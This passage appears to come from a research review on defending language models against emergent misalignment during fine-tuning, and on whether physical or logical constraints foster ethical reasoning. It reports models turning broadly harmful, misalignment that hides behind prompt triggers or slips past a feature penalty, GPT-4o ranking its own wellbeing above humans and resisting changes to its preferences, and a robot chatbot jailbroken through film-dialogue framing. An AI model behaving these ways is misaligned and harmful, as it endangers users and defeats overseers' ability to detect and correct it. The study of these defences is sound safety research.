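**Persona vectors.** The researchers ask the original model a set of questions twice, once with an instruction to be evil and once with an instruction to be helpful. The average difference in activations gives an "evil" vector e. During fine-tuning they replace the activations h at one layer with

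h + α·e

and they remove the addition afterwards. Adding evil to prevent evil sounds perverse, but the vector already supplies the shift that the bad examples call for, so gradient descent changes the parameters less in that direction.

**Inoculation prompting** does something similar with a written instruction. The researchers add "You are an evil, malicious assistant" to every training example and leave it out when they test the model.

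**Interleaved safe data.** The last method mixes ordinary helpful answers into the training set, here equal to 5% of it. Kaczér and colleagues first chose the answers at random from a general collection. They then tried selecting those that distinguish a good model from a bad one, using the score

(loss under misaligned models − loss under aligned model) / (loss under aligned model + ε)

where ε is a small number that keeps very low losses from distorting the ranking. Ignoring ε, an answer with losses of 1.5 and 1.0 scores 0.5, while one with losses of 2.2 and 2.0 scores only 0.1. The misaligned models came from the other training sets, so the selection did not depend on having seen the data it was defending against. The best version also dropped refusals, because too many of them made the model less coherent.

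The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter model, in per cent. "Broad harm" is how often the model gave misaligned answers to general questions, and "narrow task" is how often it did so on the subject of the training data.

| Defence | Legal: broad harm | Legal: incoherent general answers | Legal: narrow task | Medical: broad harm | Medical: narrow task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
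| None | 25.3 | 22.7 | 22.7 | 19.8 | 51.7 |
| Reference penalty | 2.2 | 2.3 | 8.7 | 1.6 | 35.8 |
| Feature-distance penalty | 26.8 | 19.9 | 22.0 | 20.2 | 51.3 |
| Persona vectors | 1.0 | 5.7 | 3.9 | 0.2 | 29.7 |
| Inoculation prompting | 16.5 | 13.6 | 18.1 | 9.8 | 52.5 |
| Random safe data | 2.3 | 20.0 | 21.2 | 4.4 | 52.0 |
| Selected safe data | 0.8 | 15.0 | 21.7 | 1.5 | 52.4 |

Selected safe data did best overall, removing an average of 94% of the broad harm across the four training sets while leaving the narrow task intact. Persona vectors removed slightly more, 97%, but on legal advice they also stopped most of the narrow learning. The reference penalty had the same weakness to a lesser degree, though it led to by far the most coherent answers to the general questions after legal training.

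The feature-distance penalty had no useful effect, possibly because it was too weak. Raising its weight from 0.01 to 1 made almost no difference to broad harm, performance on the narrow task or coherence, so the penalty probably did little to constrain the model. We can therefore infer little from this result about what a stronger version would do.

Each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences are weak evidence. Another table in the same paper gives 3.0% instead of 2.2% for the reference penalty on legal advice at the same setting.

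In the 32-billion-parameter model, the harmful effect was larger and the best defence was less clear. Without a defence, training on legal data made 40.8% of general answers harmful. The reference penalty cut this to 5.8%, persona vectors to 0.6%, inoculation prompting to 4.5%, and safe data to 4.0% when selected and 3.2% when chosen at random. Selection helped when the team increased the safe data to 20%, which cut harmful answers to 0.3% with selected data and 1.2% with random data. Persona vectors also almost eliminated performance on the narrow task, which fell from 31.3% to 0.9%.

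### The cost to harmless learning

To see whether the defences also obstruct harmless learning, Kaczér and colleagues invented an arithmetic task with redefined operators. In one version, + means "multiply" and × means "add". The expression (4 + 2) × (4 ÷ 2) − 2 normally equals 10. Under the new rules, the first bracket is 8 and the second is 2, so the answer is 8 + 2 − 2 = 8.

After ordinary fine-tuning, the model solved 30% of these problems. With the reference penalty it solved none, and it scored 1% and 0% on the two harder versions. The other defences did not interfere with learning. When the operators kept their usual meanings, the model scored higher with the reference penalty than with ordinary fine-tuning (48% against 37%).

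Results were better in a more realistic test, in which the researchers trained the model to answer questions about texts in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. The model scored 41.6% with ordinary fine-tuning, 44.6% with the reference penalty and 48.8% with persona vectors. The results may differ from those of the arithmetic test because the answers to the Faroese questions are in the text, so the model can partly rely on copying, whereas the new arithmetic contradicts what it already knows. Kaczér and colleagues leave open how often the problem would arise in practice.

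Persona vectors failed in reinforcement learning, where the model generates its own answers and is rewarded for good ones. Training on school mathematics raised accuracy from 66% to 91%, but with the evil vector added at full strength, accuracy fell to 38%. It reached 88% with the reference penalty and 91% with 5% safe data.

### Choosing where the reference penalty applies

The two-number model suggests why a reference penalty interferes with the task when researchers compute it on the training data. If the penalty measures the change on medical questions, it is λ(g + m)², which depends only on the sum of the two numbers. The minimum is now at g + m = 1/(1 + λ), still split equally. With λ = 1, general harmfulness falls from 0.5 to 0.25, but harmfulness on medical questions also halves.

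If the researchers compute the penalty on other questions, it becomes λg². For any positive λ, the minimum is then the narrow solution, g = 0 and m = 1. Real models are more complicated. In Kaczér and colleagues' medical test, the penalty on the training data cut broad harm by 92% and the narrow task by only 31%, much better than an equal split. But on legal advice, no weight separated the two well. At λ = 0.03 broad harm was still 18.4%, and at λ = 0.3 both broad harm and the narrow task were below 1%.

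Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, in *Selective Generalization*, tested a penalty on other questions. They trained Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice and had about 300 examples of good behaviour on other subjects. They compared seven ways of using them:

- mixing the good examples into the training data, with or without extra weight;
- a reference penalty computed only on the good examples;
- a penalty on changes in the model's activations on those examples;
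- gradient projection, which removes from each training step the part that lies along the gradient for the good examples;
- direct preference optimisation, which trains the model to prefer a good answer to a bad one;
- Safe LoRA, which projects the parameter changes onto a direction thought to represent safety;
- O-LoRA, which keeps the changes for the new task separate from those for the good examples.

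The reference penalty and direct preference optimisation best combined broad alignment with success at the narrow task. Longer training with the penalty improved the combination further. No method entirely removed the trade-off between the two, and O-LoRA did so badly that the team left it out of the plots.

Mixing in the good examples did not help, and even slightly reduced alignment. This appears to contradict Kaczér and colleagues, who got good results from random safe data. The amounts of data were similar (5% of 5,400 examples is 270), so variety is a more likely explanation for the difference. Kaczér and colleagues used a collection that covers many subjects, and mixing worked better for Azarbal and colleagues when they switched to a more diverse set of safety data. With a narrow set, the model learned to behave well on those examples and little else.

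A second experiment supports the same point. Azarbal and colleagues trained a small model to find greatest common divisors on data in which any answer a user proposed was correct. The model became better at mathematics but also learned to agree with wrong answers. Examples about capital cities in which the assistant corrected the user somewhat reduced this tendency, but only such examples about common divisors stopped it on questions about common divisors. Gradient projection gave the best trade-off, although results varied widely over six random starts.

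Safe examples can also have an effect for trivial reasons, such as their length. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a handful of good examples seemed to repair a misaligned model almost at once, but most of this effect depended on a difference in length between the good and bad answers. Once the researchers made the lengths similar, the quick repair no longer held up, and the model cycled repeatedly between misalignment and realignment. Tests of safe data should therefore use good and bad answers of similar length.

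Soligo and colleagues found another limit, which Kaczér and colleagues report. After training with a reference penalty, even a little further training without it brought the broad harm back. The model can reach the narrow solution, but the penalty has to stay in place to keep it there.

### Blocking the features linked to harm

A reference penalty discourages every kind of change. *BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) tried to penalise only the changes that cause harm. It used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents a model's activations as a large number of features, few of which are active at once. Many of these features correspond to recognisable concepts.

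They found the harmful ones in three steps:

1. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on bad financial advice until it became broadly misaligned, and listed the features that had changed most from the original.
2. They strengthened each listed feature in the original model to see whether this caused harm, and reversed the change in the misaligned model to see whether this repaired it.
3. They ranked the features that passed both tests by the size of their effect, at a strength that kept the answers coherent, and selected 20.

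They then fine-tuned the original model again with the penalty

λ × mean of [ Σ max(z_new − z_original, 0)² + Σ max(z_original − z_new, 0)² ]

Here z is the activity of a feature. The first sum covers features whose activity rises with misalignment, and the second covers those whose activity falls. If a harmful feature has an activity of 2 in the original model and 5 in the new one, it adds 3² = 9 to the penalty. If its activity drops to 1, it adds nothing. The penalty does not restrict changes in any direction that the researchers did not link to harm.

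On financial advice, broad misalignment fell from 40% without the penalty to 21% at λ = 1,000, with little effect on coherence. At λ = 100,000 it fell to 2.8%, but 12% of answers were incoherent. Training only the layers up to the one with the penalty prevented much of this incoherence.

The same 20 features also worked for other subjects. Across six training sets, the penalty at λ = 13,000 on average reduced misalignment by 93%, raised the share of incoherent answers by 2.7 percentage points and lowered performance on the narrow task by about 4%. The reduction in misalignment reached about 95% at higher values of λ, and some other ways of choosing the features did slightly better still. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found that the method gave a better trade-off than a reference penalty, inoculation prompting or adding a harmful vector during training. They did not compare it with interleaved safe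 data, which did best in Kaczér and colleagues' tests.

Penalising randomly chosen features did not work, so the choice of features matters, and it may also limit the method. Most of the six training sets consist of bad advice, and Li, Dai and colleagues found that the advice datasets they tested correspond to similar directions inside the model, while insecure code corresponds to a different one. Penalising features found with financial advice is therefore less certain to protect against training data in a very different format.

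The result also depends on what the intervention does to a feature. In *Intrinsic Guardrails*, Aneja, Mittal and colleagues removed the "evil" direction from models, and misalignment rose above 40%. Amplifying the direction reduced misalignment to below 3%. This may be because a model needs some representation of evil to avoid it. Ustaomeroglu and Qu's penalty stops a harmful feature from growing but does not delete it.

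The main weakness was that misalignment gradually returned when Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for several epochs instead of one, even with a heavy penalty. To test whether the later layers had learned to get round the blocked features, they froze those layers, but misalignment still returned. It disappeared when they copied the original model's activations at the penalised layer into the misaligned model as it generated text. The harmful signal was therefore already present at that layer, apparently carried by features outside the chosen 20. A new search found some of these features, and penalising them along with the original 20 kept misalignment lower.

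This resembles a reasoning shortcut. The network produces the behaviour the designer wanted to prevent, but in a way the penalty does not measure, so the penalty stays small. A low penalty is no evidence of safety in this case, and the developer has to keep testing the model's answers throughout training.

### Stopping training early

If harm appears only after the model has learned its task, a developer can stop training before the harm appears. Schreiber and Goldstein tested this on 12 open models from four families, with between 4 and 671 billion parameters. They trained each model on insecure code and, separately, on secure code, with two random starts. The models then completed 240 neutral sentences, such as one about what they would do to somebody who had betrayed their trust. A judge scored the completions from 0 to 10, and the difference in scores between the two versions of a model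 measured the effect of the insecure code.

Only two of the 12 models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became misaligned in both runs. Both have more than 200 billion parameters. Three others became misaligned in one of their two runs. In these seven runs, the models had learned 93% of the task on average by the last checkpoint before misalignment appeared. Stopping at that checkpoint preserved at least 90% of the task learning in five of the seven.

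The researchers could not get intermediate checkpoints of GPT-4o from OpenAI's fine-tuning service, so they instead lowered the training step size to 3% of the default. This removed about three-quarters of the misalignment and kept 98% of the task performance.

Small models seem to resist insecure code in particular, not harmful fine-tuning in general. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained on reckless medical advice, all 12 models became misaligned, including the small ones. Misalignment appeared on average after a model had learned 39% of the task, and no model could learn 90% of the task without it. Some of this measured misalignment may reflect the narrow task itself, because a benchmark about harm and safety overlaps with reckless medical advice. Kaczér and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model was also only weakly affected by insecure code, giving 4.0% harmful answers compared with 19.8%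 for medical advice.

"Safe" in this study also means only that the difference between the secure and insecure versions at a checkpoint was not statistically significant. With 720 completions for each model, a rare but serious kind of harm could go unnoticed. Early stopping takes few resources and is worth trying, but deciding when to stop requires a good test of harm.

### Harm that appears only in context

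All of these results come from asking a model ordinary questions, and a model can pass such a test and still be harmful in other circumstances. Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, trained three models only on bad medical advice. Every request included an instruction to write the reply between a start tag and an end tag.

Without that instruction, the models gave harmful answers to general questions at most 1% of the time. With it, the rate was between 12% and 23%. The training data contained no good answers, so the models had not learned when to give harmful answers by comparing good and bad examples. The instruction also worked when reworded. For one model, the original wording produced 21.8% harmful answers and two paraphrases produced 10–11%. In another version, the training prompts asked for replies that began "it looks like a duck",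 and asking instead for "it quacks like a duck" raised the rate from 17.5% to 23.8%. For financial advice, the difference was less clear, with 6–16% harmful answers even without the instruction.

This is a particular concern for inoculation prompting, which attaches the harmful training to an instruction and then tests the model without that instruction. Schreiber and Goldstein note that the method cut misalignment in GPT-4.1-mini from about 20% to 3% in earlier research, but that targeted prompts could bring much of it back. Domingues and colleagues warn that some defences hide misalignment instead of removing it. A fair test of any defence should include the format, instructions and subject of the training data, as well as paraphrases of them. Defences that use a reference penalty or safe data need the same test because they could also teach the model to behave well only in the contexts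 covered by the penalty or data.

### No direct test of a physical or logical penalty

The successful defences all bring in information about good or harmful behaviour. A reference penalty uses an earlier model that people trust, and interleaved data use answers that people consider safe. Persona vectors and inoculation prompts start from an explicit description of evil. BLOCK-EM needs a model that has already become misaligned to find the features responsible. Early stopping adds nothing to the objective but requires someone to measure harm at each checkpoint. Preparing the model beforehand can also help. *Context Awareness* reports that training Qwen 2.5 7B to have a stable character cut its severely misaligned answers from 7.0% to as low as 3.8%, although a sarcastic character made Llama 3.1 8B much worse.

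No one appears to have published an experiment that fine-tuned a language model on bad examples with a physical law or logical rule as the penalty and then measured emergent misalignment. Ahmed and colleagues tested a logical penalty on toxic text, but they did not fine-tune the model on bad examples.

In the two-number model, a useful penalty has to distinguish g from m. A penalty based on conservation of energy can't, because it depends on neither. A rule that a statement and its negation cannot both be true can't either, because a consistently malicious model can satisfy it as easily as a helpful one. The rule "if the request is harmful, refuse" mentions harm, but it would not cover the harmful answers that a misaligned model gives to innocent requests.

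The closest experiment concerns consistency training, which teaches a model to give similar outputs to related inputs, or to agree with itself over several attempts. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, applied seven such methods to 108 models that they had deliberately fine-tuned to misbehave. The general objective is

average of d( f(x, τ₁), f(x, τ₂) )

where x is a prompt, τ₁ and τ₂ are two ways of presenting it or of generating the answer, f is the output or internal state, and d measures the difference. This is a kind of logical requirement, since it asks for agreement without saying what the answer should be.

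Consistency training usually reduced emergent misalignment. The two most successful methods did so in about three-quarters of runs. One had the model revise its own drafts, and the other kept only answers that agreed across different formats. But all seven methods made flattery worse more often than better. Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training weakens already erratic behaviour and strengthens stable behaviour.

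Even in the favourable result, consistency may have contributed little. Further tests showed that much of the improvement came from fine-tuning the models on their own answers, without selecting the consistent ones. The experiments also applied the methods after the harmful training, so they tested repair rather than prevention. A direct test of a logical penalty would apply it during the harmful fine-tuning and include a control with the same extra training text but no penalty.

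## Judging the claim that constraints encourage ethical reasoning

The claim that physical and logical constraints encourage ethical reasoning appears to have no direct experimental support. It rests on arguments, and the closest experiments train models on ethical principles or examples of safe behaviour.

### The strongest case for the claim

Many harms begin with a mistake about the facts, such as when a nurse misreads a dose or an engineer underestimates the load on a beam. A model whose outputs obey physical laws and don't contradict each other has fewer ways to make such mistakes. Logic can also expose unfairness. Someone who believes that equal work deserves equal pay, that two employees do equal work, and that one of them should earn less has to give up at least one of these beliefs.

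*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) develops the argument furthest for physical harm. It proposes that developers prove an AI system is safe instead of only testing it. The proof needs a world model that predicts the effects of the system's actions, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks the system against both. For a machine that makes DNA, the specification could be that it never produces certain pathogens. Civil engineering provides a precedent. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory has since cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade.

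An obvious objection is that the world is too complicated to model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that an AI able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would itself have to predict the world well, so good enough models must be possible. The guarantee can also allow for errors. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a plan that the verifier has proved safe is actually safe with probability at least

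(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 0.001, this is 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000, so long plans need a very accurate model.

Philosophers have also developed deontic logic, the logic of obligation. It adds an operator O to ordinary logic, so that O(p) means "p ought to be the case". An ethical code forbids p if it implies O(not p), and permits p if it doesn't. Selmer Bringsjord and colleagues proposed in 2006 that a robot should act only when it can prove from a formal ethical code that the action is permissible. People could then check the robot's reasoning line by line.

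One problem with the standard logic of obligation is that "you ought to post the letter" implies "you ought to post the letter or burn it", and a robot could satisfy the second duty by burning the letter. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a more practical scheme for self-driving cars, a "rulebook" that ranks rules by importance. A car could then cross a lane marking to avoid a cyclist. In situations its designers did not plan for, it would follow a smaller set of core rules.

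The most speculative argument is that moral principles might share the structure of physical law. The blog post *Moral gauge theory* observes that models often generalise well when they learn something that stays the same while the surroundings change. For example, a classifier that has seen cows only in green pastures may fail to recognise one on a beach, unless it has learned to ignore the background. In physics, symmetries of this kind lead to conservation laws. The post proposes giving every text a moral score and treating ethical theories as different coordinate systems. Whatever stays the same across theories would count as moral truth, and a model that learned it might remain reliable in new conditions.

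The post's author has serious reservations. The post doesn't identify the symmetry that ethics is supposed to have or explain how to build the system, and the author concedes that moral theories can't be checked against measurements. The post also has no firm answer to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good measure when people optimise for it.

The mathematics has two further problems. First, one term in the proposed objective penalises different scores for texts with similar meanings, and a model can reduce that term to zero by giving every text the same score. A second term, which encodes moral principles, would have to prevent this, and people would have to write that term. Second, the post's equations come from electromagnetism, where one symmetry reverses the sign of every field value without changing any observable quantity. If the field is a moral score, that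 symmetry swaps good and bad.

### A parcel dropped from a drone

A simple example shows where the step from physics to ethics fails. A drone drops a 2 kg parcel from a height of 20 m. Ignoring air resistance, the time to the ground, the speed on landing and the energy of the impact are

t = √(2 × 20 / 9.8) = 2.0 s

v = 9.8 × t = 19.8 m/s

E = 2 × 9.8 × 20 = 392 J

A network that predicts these values has a residual of zero whether the parcel lands on grass or on a person. A penalty on the residual therefore does not favour one landing over the other.

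A more detailed model doesn't change this. If the designer adds the mechanics of bone and tissue, the network also predicts the injury, but a correct prediction of a fractured skull has zero residual, just like a correct prediction of flattened grass. The added detail is useful to anyone who wants to avoid the injury, but it doesn't create the wish to avoid it.

Now suppose that a regulator caps the impact energy at 80 J. The designer can add the penalty

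λ × max(E − 80, 0)

which charges the original drop for an excess of 312 J. The drone can comply by descending to about 4.1 m before it lets go, or by fitting a parachute that slows the parcel to 8.9 m/s. This constraint does reduce harm, and mechanics makes it easy to apply. But mechanics did not supply the figure of 80. To choose it, people had to decide how much risk to bystanders is acceptable in return for quicker deliveries, and whether to protect a typical adult or a small child. Dalrymple and colleagues accept this point, since their definition of a guaranteed safe system includes risk criteria that society should ideally settle by collective deliberation.

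The cap is also the same whether the parcel lands on grass or on a person. It forbids a harmless drop into an empty field, even if the parcel contains a defibrillator and someone nearby is in cardiac arrest. The designer could instead penalise the energy multiplied by the probability that somebody is underneath. At 392 J, a probability of 0.001 gives a penalty of 0.39 and a probability of 0.9 gives 353. This version distinguishes the two landings, but only because the designer has added a detector for people and decided that hitting them is bad.

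Robot designers face the same difficulty. Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026), which reports on a paper in *Science Robotics*, contrasts pouring hot water into a mug with pouring it onto someone's hand. The researchers also describe how framing instructions as film dialogue led a chatbot to deliver an explosive device, despite the robot manufacturer's safeguards. That delivery obeys the laws of mechanics, as any other would. The researchers recommend explicit rules in the system's instructions, safety checks at several stages, and training data about which actions are safe in which circumstances.

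Physics doesn't even supply all the relevant facts. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a perfect model of physical dynamics would not reveal whether a molecule is toxic to humans, because toxicity also depends on what human cells are like. Someone has to find this out by observation.

### What a moral rule needs in new conditions

A physical constraint is useful in new conditions if it is still true, software can still evaluate it, it narrows the possible answers, and its terms refer to the right things. The same tests can be applied to moral rules.

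| Rule | Still true? | Can software evaluate it? | Does it narrow the answer? | Are its terms grounded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling objects accelerate at 9.8 m/s² | Yes, near the ground and with little air resistance | Yes, from the path | Yes, to one path for each starting point and speed | Yes, in distance and time |
| Keep impacts below 80 J | Usually, but perhaps not in an emergency | Yes, from mass and speed | Yes, to low or slow drops | Yes |
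| Do not injure anyone | With exceptions, such as surgery | Only by forecasting the consequences | Yes, but many actions remain | Only if the system recognises people and injuries |
| Act rightly | Always | No | No | No |

The more general a moral rule is, the less it tends to help decide a particular case. "Act rightly" has no exceptions because it leaves every hard decision open. The energy cap is precise, but emergencies can make it the wrong rule. Some moral rules, such as a ban on torture, may be both precise and free of exceptions, but a list of such bans leaves most everyday decisions open.

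Physical laws have limits too. A falling feather doesn't accelerate at 9.8 m/s² for long, and the figure decreases with altitude. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a specification should require the system to stay within conditions where the theory is known to be accurate. A moral rule could include a similar clause, such as requiring the drone to ask a person before acting in a situation its designers did not foresee. Such a clause is sensible engineering, but it leaves the ethical reasoning to the person.

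Checking whether an output breaks a rule is often harder than stating the rule. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful can depend on the user's health, finances or family, and the software may have no information about these. A designer could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful, but there is no reliable way to read a model's beliefs. The designer could also measure something that usually accompanies harm, such as complaints, but a system that optimises strongly for few complaints might make it difficult to complain.

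Grounding matters here, as it did for the rule about refusing harmful requests, because a drone can satisfy a ban on hitting people by failing to detect them.

### From "is" to "ought"

The parcel example illustrates an old problem in philosophy. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume complained that writers on morality move from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be without explaining the step. "The parcel will hit someone with 392 J" and "such an impact can kill" are both facts, but they imply that the drone ought to hold on to the parcel only if we add that drones ought not to kill people.

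In one reply, Arthur Prior pointed out in 1960 that an "ought" can follow from a fact by logic alone. For example, "tea is popular in England" implies that either tea is popular in England or drones ought to drop parcels on people. The inference is valid but useless, because the first half already makes the conclusion true, whatever drones ought to do.

John Searle argued in 1964 that if Jones has promised to pay Smith five dollars, Jones has taken on an obligation and therefore ought to pay. Critics answer that this conclusion follows only for someone who already accepts the practice of promising and its rule that people ought to keep their word.

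Moral naturalists reject the gap because they think moral facts are a kind of natural fact, perhaps about what makes living things flourish or suffer, much as water turned out to be H₂O. If they are right, an AI could in principle discover moral truths by studying the world. But the relevant facts would come mainly from biology, psychology and social life, because physical laws such as conservation of energy hold equally well in flourishing and miserable societies.

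A last reply is that goals create a kind of "ought". If the operator wants nobody to be hurt, the drone ought not to drop the parcel on a person. Engineers routinely reason this way, and they need physics to work out what a goal requires. For the claim about constraints, though, all of these replies except Prior's rely on something that mechanics leaves out: a social practice, a theory of flourishing or a goal.

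Perhaps an AI could learn the missing values by watching what people do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that observation is not enough. They divide a person into a reward function R, which scores how much the person values each action, and a planner p, which turns those values into behaviour and includes all the person's biases:

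behaviour = p(R)

Suppose that a customer always chooses tea over coffee. There are at least three explanations:

- The customer values tea at 1 and coffee at 0, and picks the higher value.
- The customer values tea at −1 and coffee at 0, and picks the lower value.
- The customer values neither and picks tea regardless.

All three predict the same choices, so more observations of the customer can't separate them. Asking the customer doesn't solve this in principle either, because the answer is also behaviour, and someone who acts against their own values might also describe those values as the opposite of what they are.

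Preferring the simplest explanation, as many regularisers do, may not select the sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Reversing both adds little more than two minus signs to the program, so the perverse explanation is almost as simple as the sensible one. They also argue, without a full proof, that the sensible explanation is more complex than some absurd ones because it has to describe human biases in detail. For instance, it would have to explain why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

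An AI in this position has no safe option, because whatever it does, there is some possible reward function under which its loss is at least half of the worst possible loss.

People nevertheless judge each other's preferences every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann explain this by shared assumptions about which values are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions and describe their result as an instance of Hume's problem. A physical law, a consistency rule and a preference for simplicity are therefore not enough for an AI to learn human values, but it could still learn a good deal about them from people once somebody has supplied normative assumptions.

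### Coherent preferences can be bad

Logical constraints would still be ethically valuable if consistent values tended to be good ones, but logic gives no reason to expect this. If a model prefers A to B, B to C and A to C, reversing all three preferences gives another consistent ranking. In the example about pay, the employer can remove the contradiction by deciding that equal work does not deserve equal pay.

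In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled sets of three outcomes formed a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The researchers could also summarise the choices well by giving each outcome a number, called its utility.

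To compare quantities of different things, they fitted the formula

U(N) = a × ln N + b

where N is the quantity, such as the number of lives saved, and a and b depend on what is being counted. For GPT-4o, about ten American lives had the same utility as one Japanese life. If a is the same for both countries, this requires only that b be higher for Japan by a × ln 10, or about 2.3a. The formula is perfectly consistent, and the values are appalling. GPT-4o also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Across the models, greater scale brought both more coherent preferences and more opposition to having those preferences changed.

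Two later papers found less coherence. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) rewrote 100 of the outcomes in seven versions each, from least to most desirable, and compared each version with 30 fixed alternatives. A coherent model should choose a better version at least as often as a worse one. Win rates of 0.35, 0.50 and 0.48 for three successive versions count as a failure because the rate falls from 0.50 to 0.48.

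The three sizes of GPT-5.4 passed between 25% and 54% of these tests without step-by-step reasoning, and between 58% and 74% with it. The middle-sized model did best in both cases. The test is strict, since one small dip among seven values is enough to fail. Other language models wrote and checked the seven versions.

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, asked five models to make similar choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and also with no context. The broad ranking of outcomes held up, but exchange rates between them changed by a factor of 2.47 at the median. A change of that size would turn ten American lives per Japanese life into about four or 25. (GPT-4o was not among the five models, so this is only an illustration.)

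These results cast doubt on the idea that a model has one fixed set of values. They also show why coherence matters: if a model's preferences change with the context, its good choices in one setting are weak evidence about its choices in another. Ajayi and colleagues argue that trust requires values that are both coherent and reasonable, and they suggest using their test as a training signal for coherence. A logical penalty could plausibly make a model more coherent too, but Africa and Mani's results on flattery suggest that whether this is an improvement depends on the model's values.

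### Training on ethical frameworks

Developers can also train a model on ethical principles directly. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, asked whether a narrow set of good examples can make a model behave well more broadly, which would be the reverse of emergent misalignment. (The *Emergent Alignment* paper that proposed a loss term based on the model's own ethical judgement is a different work.)

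They worked as follows:

1. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a small open model, to be helpful but gave it no safety training.
2. They gave it harmful requests and collected its answers, most of them harmful.
3. A much larger model, Hermes 3, criticised and rewrote each answer over several rounds to fit a written "constitution" of ten articles.
4. They fine-tuned the small model on 500 rewritten answers and 500 ordinary helpful ones.

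They repeated this with four constitutions. The consequentialist one judges actions by their results, the deontological one by duties and prohibitions, and the virtue-based one by excellence of character and judgement. The fourth, which they call subordinate, adapts Aristotle's notorious account of the "natural slave" and tells the model to serve goals set by humans.

For each constitution, one model learned from all kinds of harmful requests, a second only from requests about harassment, and a third only from requests about illegal acts. The researchers removed harassment examples that touched on chemical or biological dangers and checked that none of the examples about illegal acts involved misinformation, so that they could test each narrow model on a subject absent from its safety training. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers to 240 requests from HarmBench, a standard safety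 test, and to the requests on the unseen subjects.

| Constitution | All requests: broad training | All requests: harassment only | All requests: illegal acts only | Chemical and biological: harassment only | Misinformation: illegal acts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtue-based | 4.4 | 22.0 | 9.5 | 44.3 | 13.3 |
| Deontological | 6.3 | 22.8 | 10.2 | 36.7 | 15.2 |
| Consequentialist | 7.8 | 18.5 | 13.3 | 31.9 | 24.4 |
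| Subordinate | 15.8 | 35.8 | 19.4 | 44.3 | 28.9 |

Before safety training, the model gave harmful answers to 92.1% of all requests, 97.6% of the chemical and biological ones and 90.7% of those about misinformation. Narrow training therefore had a large effect on unseen subjects. The effect was incomplete, since models trained only on harassment still answered between a third and almost half of the chemical and biological requests harmfully. (That category is milder than it sounds. One example that the paper prints asks where to buy party drugs.)

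The best constitution also changed with the training data. The virtue-based model was safest after broad training, while the consequentialist model was safest after training on harassment. But each figure comes from one trained model, questioned five times, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance in training.

The results don't show how much the ethical content contributed. All four constitutions lead to refusals. When the question is how to ruin a co-worker's reputation, one rewritten answer appeals to the consequences, another to the co-worker's dignity and a third to honesty, but none of them helps. The paper lists no model trained on plain refusals to the same requests. Without one, we can't tell whether a model learned to reason about right and wrong or to turn down requests that sound harmful. The safety test can't separate the two either, because every request in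 it is harmful, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

Del Pinal and colleagues address part of this objection by showing the models 360 statements about ethics and asking whether each was something they would say. After training on harassment alone, the deontological model's answers fitted duty-based ethics for 96% of the relevant statements and utilitarian ethics for 35%. For the consequentialist model, the figures were 32% and 84%. The original model, from which both were trained, had scored 63% and 61%. Training on illegal acts produced smaller differences in the same directions. The subordinate models matched their constitution less clearly, and the original model already agreed with 93% of the virtue-based statements, which left little room for improvement on those.

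This is good evidence that the models learned more than a general tendency to be agreeable or careful. They learned to endorse a particular theory on questions that their training did not cover. But they may not act on the theory they endorse. A stronger test would observe what the models do in situations where the theories recommend different actions, such as when breaking a promise would prevent a greater harm.

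The experiment also provides little evidence about constraints imposed as penalties or built-in rules, because the constitutions shaped the training examples and the small model learned from those examples in the ordinary way.

### Learning a constraint from demonstrations

Learning the constraint itself from examples comes closer to the original claim. In *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents*, Chua, Wang and Yao (2025) propose inferring safety rules from demonstrations of good and bad behaviour, then penalising an agent for breaking them. They tested the idea on a very small grid of 25 rooms, described to the agent in sentences such as "You are in room (2, 1)". The agent starts in one corner and has to reach the opposite one without entering a danger zone.

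The agent learns a table C, which estimates for each room and direction the probability that a move leads into danger. Moves from safe demonstrations have a target of 0 and moves from unsafe ones a target of 1. The agent then maximises

sum over steps of 0.99ᵗ × (R − 0.5 × C)

where R is 1 on reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. This is a soft constraint. Walking through one danger zone on the way to the goal scores roughly 0.45, which is worse than taking a safe route but better than never arriving.

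After 100 rounds of training, the researchers added a second danger zone. They compared the learned constraint with no constraint and with a hand-written one, first for a simple agent that stores its policy in a table and then for one based on DistilBERT, a small language model. The results table gives averages over ten trials. An episode can include several violations.

| Agent and constraint | Safe arrivals, before | Violations per episode, before | Safe arrivals, after | Violations per episode, after |
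|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, none | 16% | 1.76 | 19% | 2.59 |
| Simple, learned | 21% | 0.83 | 23% | 1.52 |
| Simple, hand-written | 21% | 1.10 | 21% | 1.86 |
| DistilBERT, none | 30% | 1.34 | 29% | 2.18 |
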